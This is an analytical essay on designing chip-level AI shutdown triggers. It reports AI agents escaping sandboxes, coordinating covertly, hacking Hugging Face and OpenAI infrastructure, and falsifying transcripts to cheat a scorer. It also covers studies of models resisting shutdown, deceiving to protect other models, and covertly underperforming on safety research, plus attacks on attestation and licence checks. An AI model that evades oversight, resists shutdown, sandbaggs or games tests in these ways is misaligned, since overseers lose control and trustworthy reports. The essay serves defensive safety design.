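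Nvidia's mining limiter shows how a commercial restriction can fail on many devices at once. In February 2021, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a graphics card designed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. The following month, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its driver that removed the limit in some set-ups. Independent programmers worked on defeating the limit in later cards, and by May 2022 mining software could run most of them at full speed.

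Users could benefit from either failure without opening a card. A licence check would be simpler than the limiter, but it could still fail through the same kind of accident if the manufacturer released signed test firmware that skipped the check. Test firmware should therefore carry a different signature that chips in customers' data centres reject.

### What cheap attacks mean for attestation

Leases on weights and proof that a chip has used up its old licences both depend on attestation. In many of these systems, a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor produces part of the attestation evidence. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 show that these environments give weak protection against a company with physical access to the server.

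The parts for Battering RAM, a 2025 attack from KU Leuven, cost less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, can be used against the keys that sign attestation reports. Both worked on servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the newer type that hobbyists could carry out for under $1,000, whereas earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

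Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine with a fully trusted, up-to-date status, which let them sign false reports for unprotected programs. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting evidence from a different computer. In the rented hall, a key server that received such evidence could release the weights to an unprotected machine, which would keep them after the lease ended. A successful attack on one server would be enough to bypass the trigger on a large scale.

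The latest physical attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), needs only a brief visit to the server and $159 of parts, not counting research and assembly. The researchers used it to forge the report that is supposed to show which software an Intel-protected virtual machine started with. An operator could do this to its own virtual machine even with Intel's stronger memory-protection setting turned on. According to SC Media, the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's system, and a simple software patch can't fix the problem.

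Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on its current processors through an update. The companies' position is reasonable for customers who rent servers in a well-guarded building, but a shutdown trigger has to work even when the adversary controls the building's guards.

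Other attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a software attack that a dishonest cloud company could use to forge AMD attestation reports. It worked every time, and AMD has issued firmware updates for it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software attack that extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. An update can't replace a secret fixed in the hardware, so anyone who has extracted it could probably keep signing convincing reports after a patch.

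These results show a gap in the requirement for the rented hall, which assumes an operator who "does not open the chips". An operator can attach a cheap device to a server's memory without opening a chip, so the laboratory should rewrite the requirement to cover the whole server and put seals on the server cases.

Some proposed remedies also assume a trustworthy operator. Chuang and colleagues mention checking that a server is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from listed processors known to be in one. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its machines alongside the usual attestation, because well-guarded data centres are harder to attack. An endorsement from the operator of the rented hall would add no assurance. The laboratory would have to control the servers itself, for example by keeping them in a locked cage under its own cameras.

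None of these attacks targeted a licence check inside an AI chip. A chip that checks signatures with its own circuits would still halt even if the server beside it were sending false reports. If the operator has physical access, the trigger should therefore rely on the chip to stop the agent and use attestation as one of several sources of evidence.

### Getting around the trigger without tampering

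An operator may not need to defeat the trigger if it can run the agent on other machines. The simplest to use are older chips that have no licence check. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of such chips is growing, so every year of delay makes the problem larger. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that, once a manufacturer begins serious work, chips with built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest from frontier development. The older chips could still run agents after that.

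Operators could also avoid the trigger by using chips made for other purposes. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines converting gaming cards for use in AI data centres. New chips could also be diverted before they receive a separate security processor. Petrie and colleagues note that pairing would make these chips useless, because each AI chip would work only with its own security processor.

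The main defence against unlicensed chips is to repeat the laboratory's original count of the chips in the hall during later inspections. Between visits, the laboratory can compare the hall's power use with what the listed chips should draw. A hundred hidden chips using 700 watts each would add 70 kilowatts, or 10% of the licensed chips' full load. Both checks work only in buildings the laboratory knows about.

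Moving the work abroad is harder to prevent. For chips that the operator owns, a regulator can use timed location checks, but it has to base the distance limit on the speed of light, since no signal can travel faster. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. Signals in ordinary fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. A regulator who used the fibre figure would set the limit at 200 kilometres, and an operator with a faster radio link could be farther away than that. The check also locates whatever holds the chip's signing key, so a copied key would give a false position.

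Location checks don't help if the operator runs a copy of the model on rented foreign chips that no regulator monitors. Inspectors at home can look for signs that the weights have left the data hall, but to stop the foreign copy, the other country must inspect its data centres or order the cloud company to shut the copy down.

Signing keys can leak, so they need to be replaced regularly, which is known as key rotation. The authorizer could keep its main key in a vault and use it once a month to approve a temporary key for signing licences. If a thief stole a temporary key at a random moment and nobody noticed, it would stay valid for about two weeks on average. The chips must enforce the expiry date with a clock the operator can't change. Programming the chips to reject old keys once they receive a newer one isn't enough, because an operator with a stolen key could withhold the newer one.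 A public key built into the circuit, as in Petrie's 2025 design, can't be rotated, so that design relies more on quorums and on separate keys for small batches of chips.

To check whether the licence key has been stolen, the authorizer can compare the licences it has signed with those the chips have used. If it signed 30,000 in a month and inspectors found evidence of 31,000, somebody else was probably signing licences too. The inspectors should read the chips' counters directly, since an operator with the stolen key may also be able to forge attestation reports.

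Insiders can help the operator with any of these methods. A technician could replace a seal, an engineer at the manufacturer could leak firmware, and an inspector could ignore an extra server. The laboratory can send inspectors in randomly chosen pairs, and the authorizer can replace its keys whenever someone with access leaves.

A secret bypass is also more likely to be exposed when more people are involved. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the emissions deception. Suppose each person involved in a bypass has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 64%. With five, it is about 10%. Modifying 1,000 chips by hand probably requires a large team, whereas using a stolen key may involve only a few people. Rewards and legal protection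 for whistleblowers are therefore most useful against companies that modify chips by hand. They are less dependable against states, which can assign hundreds of specialists to a project and have long experience of keeping such work secret.

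## Keeping the AI system from bypassing the trigger

Seals and paired inspectors protect the trigger from people, but the agent in the rented hall works through software and networks. The operator uses some of the same software and networks to monitor and stop the agent, so the agent may be able to disable the trigger without touching a server or getting anyone's help. The July 2026 break-in is the best evidence of how much an agent can reach, because it happened on real networks that OpenAI thought it had closed off.

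### What OpenAI's agents reached in July 2026

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But every sandbox could install software from one shared package server, which was connected to the internet.

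OpenAI traces the problem to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May, an agent used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, which erased the notes, but by 8 July agents had restored their internet access and their message board.

About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They divided up the work, and one agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. These figures are approximate because METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

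The agents were trying to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. None of this helped the agents, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had found the answer.

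At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and credentials. That attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR could not find out why they ended, but OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so nobody had ordered them to stop. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they stole the package server's signing key, forged administrator credentials and eventually took control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual requests on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model that had driven the attack.

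Several controls failed or were missing. The sandbox depended on a shared server with unknown flaws, and the monitoring that might have raised an alarm was not running on these tests. OpenAI had also left out the standing instructions and safety filters it uses in its public products. In a later test, restoring ChatGPT's software and instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That reduction depends partly on the agent following instructions, but a shutdown trigger must work even if the agent ignores them.

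### Removing the agent's access

An agent could defeat a trigger through any part it can read, change or influence. The July agents cheated in several of these ways, and an agent could use the same methods to keep itself running.

| What the agent could act on | Evidence that agents can reach it | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping code | Agents took administrator control of a research cluster | Enforce the stop outside any machine the agent can administer |
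| The monitor's inputs | Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts | Record activity from outside the sandbox |
| The permission server | Agents stole a server's signing key | Keep authorization keys offline |
| Other agents | About 1,200 agents shared a hidden message board | Give agents no shared place to write, and require signed instructions |
| Copies of itself | Agents reached other companies' servers | Encrypt the weights and cap outgoing data |
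| The people who decide | Models have deceived simulated developers | Base the decision on evidence the agent can't write |

The laboratory can test whether the stopping code is separate by giving the agent full administrator rights on its own machine and then firing the trigger. If the agent still stops, the trigger doesn't depend on the agent lacking those rights.

The monitor's inputs need similar care. In some of the July transcripts, the recorded command differed from the one that ran. A second record, made by the network equipment or by the software that hosts the sandbox, would show what happened. A mismatch between the two records could serve as a tripwire.

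Taking the authorization keys offline doesn't protect the machine that delivers licences. On 4 July the agents used OpenAI's package server so heavily that it crashed. A similar crash at the regulator's server would block a shutdown that depends on a stop order, but in a dead-man design it would cut off the agent's own licences. The agent could still try to make the server approve licences that the regulator meant to refuse, so the server should accept only requests in a fixed format, such as a list of chips and nonces, and have no other connection to the hall.

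Other agents can supply false authority as well as information. In July one agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few destroyed material to stop the transfer of private data, but a trigger can't depend on such an agent being present. If only signed instructions count as permission, software can reject an unsigned "GO" even when the agent accepts it.

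The risk also applies to monitors that are AI models. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on research in which models used deception to prevent other models from being shut down. A model that screens alarms should therefore not be able to cancel a stop on its own.

A cap on outgoing data can slow an agent that tries to copy its own weights to another site. If the weights take up one terabyte and the cap lets six gigabytes leave the data hall each day, the transfer would take about 167 days even if the agent used the whole allowance. The cap has to cover every route out of the hall, including the approved ones, and it does nothing about copies made before it was installed.

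### Whether agents obey an order to stop

Nobody told the July agents to stop during the attack on Hugging Face, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have resisted. The best-known experiments on that question come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

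When the user's message explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, resistance fell sharply, to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger version, which put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction", brought Grok 4 down to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance instead rose under strict wording, from 93% to 97%.

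The position of the command may explain the difference. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, reports that models in these tests resisted more when the command was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. A developer would expect less resistance to a command in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

Newer models usually obey a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted such a request and recorded what the model did next. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

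GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests in each setting. The smaller Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of tests based on command-line tasks. If the operator of the rented hall relied on such requests to stop 1,000 sessions, about three would continue at a 0.3% failure rate and 117 at an 11.7% rate.

Four models each had no failures in 3,000 tests on recorded sessions with real software developers. If those tests were independent, the rule of thumb for trials with no failures would put each model's failure rate below 0.1%. But the tests came from only 50 recordings. If all the tests from one recording always had the same result, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 6%.

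In a smaller set of tests without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. A model that obeys every request is easy for a saboteur to stop, but if it doubts every request, its operator will have trouble stopping it. Signing the requests eases both problems but doesn't remove them. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was genuine.

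These tests measure only how a model replies to a request. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would receive a perfect score.

### Why models resist

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the resistance. The model may be trying to finish its task, it may have two conflicting instructions with no clear priority, or it may be acting to preserve itself. Resistance that serves the task should disappear once the task is finished, and resistance caused by ambiguity should disappear when the instructions state the priority clearly. Resistance caused by self-preservation should continue after both changes and grow stronger if the model is given information that it will be erased.

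Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a version of Palisade's experiment that tests all of these predictions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. The definition of compliance was strict, because the model had to trigger its own shutdown in its very next action:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
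| Advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. The results fit the first two explanations and are evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, though Google DeepMind acknowledges that they don't rule out a weak one. In 89% of the runs where the model disobeyed despite the advance notice, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

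A commenter on the post objects that a clear instruction may outweigh a model's motive to stay on without removing it. The commenter argues that if a model can work out that staying on helps it finish a maths test, it could work out the same about many other goals, and that developers can't write an instruction for every case. The objection is reasonable, and an experiment in which models nearly always follow instructions can't settle it.

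Ambiguity also can't explain all the newer results. In *ShutdownMod*, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then asked for a delay because its work was complete but not yet submitted. In another case, Kimi was told that the token budget was nearly used up and that it should stop, and it decided to hurry and apply its fix. In both cases, Kimi seems more likely to have been pursuing its task than to have been confused by the request. In the command-line tests, though, the most common stated reason was doubt that the request was real, given in 39% of failures, although a model's stated reason may not be its true one.

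Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from Palisade's study, since it used a single harmless task and most of the thirteen models did not show a lasting problem. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI systems will generally resist shutdown. But a trigger has to work even in the rare session where the agent resists, whatever the reason. All the goals in these tests also came from the instructions, so the results are weak evidence about a model that acquired a harmful goal in training.

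### What hardware enforcement leaves open

Forzani's reason for moving the switch into the chip is that software safeguards run in the same layer as the AI system they are supposed to restrain. An agent can't rewrite a circuit, so if the chip counts down its own licence and no software can alter the count, even an agent with every administrator password in the data hall will stop when the licence runs out.

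The agent could still get around the licence requirement by breaking into the regulator's server, as the July agents broke into OpenAI's package server, or by exploiting a mistake in the chip's firmware like those researchers have found in other security chips. It could also use its remaining hours to move to chips that have no licence check.

Persuading people may be easier than any of these. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in limited-scope simulated security exercises. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model sometimes created fake identities, contacted simulated developers and tried to get malicious code into their projects. *The Law of Stop* adds that when models undermined human oversight in sabotage exercises, the evaluators' inattention and trust contributed as much as the models' skill.

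An agent could use the same methods on the officer at the regulator. It might send a convincing explanation for a forbidden connection, or a message that appears to come from a worried client. The officer should see measurements that the agent can't edit, and any explanation from the agent should arrive separately and carry no authority. Requiring several people to approve continued running also helps, provided they don't all read the same message. If none of them answers, the licence should lapse.

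### Triggers that AI models write or review

A model could also weaken the trigger before anyone installs it. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without telling its users (quoted in the newsletter thezvi, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions.

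To measure the effect, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, states that the gap of six percentage points narrowed only to 4.7 when OpenAI excluded open refusals and every case where the model's reasoning mentioned holding back. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded every case where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was deliberately obstructing safety research. It has not found the exact cause, but considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

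For a shutdown trigger, a model's reason for holding back matters less than the work it leaves undone. A laboratory might ask a model to look for ways around the licence check, which resembles the tasks that gave Astra ethical doubts. The model could search half-heartedly and report that it found nothing.

The effect on a review could be large. In the tests on security firmware described earlier, the better model found 17 of 34 known bugs. Suppose a reviewer finds a given flaw half the time, and the laboratory runs five independent reviews. If each review became less effective in the same proportion as Astra's work, its chance of finding the flaw would fall from 50% to about 31%:

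*chance that all five miss the flaw at full effort = 0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3%*

*chance that all five miss it at reduced effort = 0.69<sup>5</sup> ≈ 16%*

The laboratory can measure a reviewer model's effort by planting known flaws in the code and counting how many the model finds. The laboratory can also copy OpenAI's method and submit the code twice, once with neutral names that hide its purpose. If the model finds more flaws in the neutral version, its other safety reviews are suspect. Using reviewers from different developers would also help, because they are less likely to share a reluctance.

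When a model writes the trigger, the strongest protection is evidence that is equally good whoever wrote it, such as a formal proof that a small checking program accepts. People still have to check that the list of properties the proof covers leaves nothing out. UK AISI tests some models before release for sabotage of safety research, including by starting a model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it continues. A laboratory could run a similar test on the model it plans to use to write the trigger.

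### What failed bypass attempts show, and when a certificate should lapse

Suppose the laboratory lets the agent attack the trigger 1,000 times and every attempt fails. This supports a success rate below about 0.3% per attempt, for that model in those conditions. If the operator later ran 10,000 sessions a day and the agent tried once in each, a rate just under 0.3% would mean almost 30 successful attempts a day. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts below 1%, the rate would have to be below about one in a million, and the laboratory would need to see about three million attempts fail, with no successes, to show it.

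Even that calculation assumes that the agents work separately. METR found that the July agents together achieved things that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The laboratory should therefore include attacks by large groups of agents that can share what they learn.

Failed attempts to bypass a barrier are much weaker evidence about a more capable model than about the model tested. OpenAI describes an internal model, built for long tasks, that tried to publish its results on a public website, which its sandbox was supposed to prevent. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same barrier, but this one kept trying and found a way through in about an hour. A laboratory that had tested the sandbox only with the earlier models would have seen every attempt fail, even though the weakness was already there.

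Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra, the newer model, needed less supervision.

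A model might also fail on purpose. Transformer quotes OpenAI's assessment that the company probably couldn't catch Astra covertly holding back in a test. The laboratory can again plant a weakness of known difficulty. If the model doesn't find it, its failure to find others is poor evidence that the trigger is secure.

A certificate should therefore list the models, tools, number of agents and amount of computing power that the laboratory tested, and lapse when any of several things happens:

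- **The operator changes the model.** Retraining counts, because it can alter behaviour that the trigger relies on. When asked to control its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express. A monitor that worked well on the first of these could miss far more on the third.
- **The agent gains new tools, or can run for longer.** OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the July incident, so the same model may need a new test if the operator raises its computing limit.
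- **A model passes a set level of hacking ability.** Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that earlier benchmarks and expert assessments had already implied that such an attack was possible. A threshold based on similar measurements could therefore give a useful warning. OpenAI already works this way to some extent, having extended its monitoring on 7 August after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking ability.
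- **Somebody finds a flaw in a part that the trigger uses.** The laboratory should then look for related flaws before anyone restarts the agents. OpenAI's timeline dates both the rebuilt server and the agents' return to the internet to 8 July.
- **A fixed period ends.** Other people's models also improve, and one of them could attack the trigger from outside even if the agent in the hall never changes.

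Parts of the certificate can expire at different times. A proof that the chip stops at zero remains valid for a more capable agent as long as its assumptions hold. Test results for the monitor, the sandbox and the people who respond to alarms depend much more on the model, so those parts should expire first.

The rules also have to apply before a model's release. The July attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and the damage happened while OpenAI was measuring the model's abilities. A laboratory should therefore run a new model's first hacking tests in a separate, more isolated cluster, under a trigger it has certified on the assumption that the agent is more capable than any it has tested.

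When a certificate lapses, the regulator can enforce that by refusing the next licence. But the chips can't distinguish between models, so the regulator needs another way to detect whether the operator has changed the model, such as comparing a hash of the running weights with the one in the certificate.
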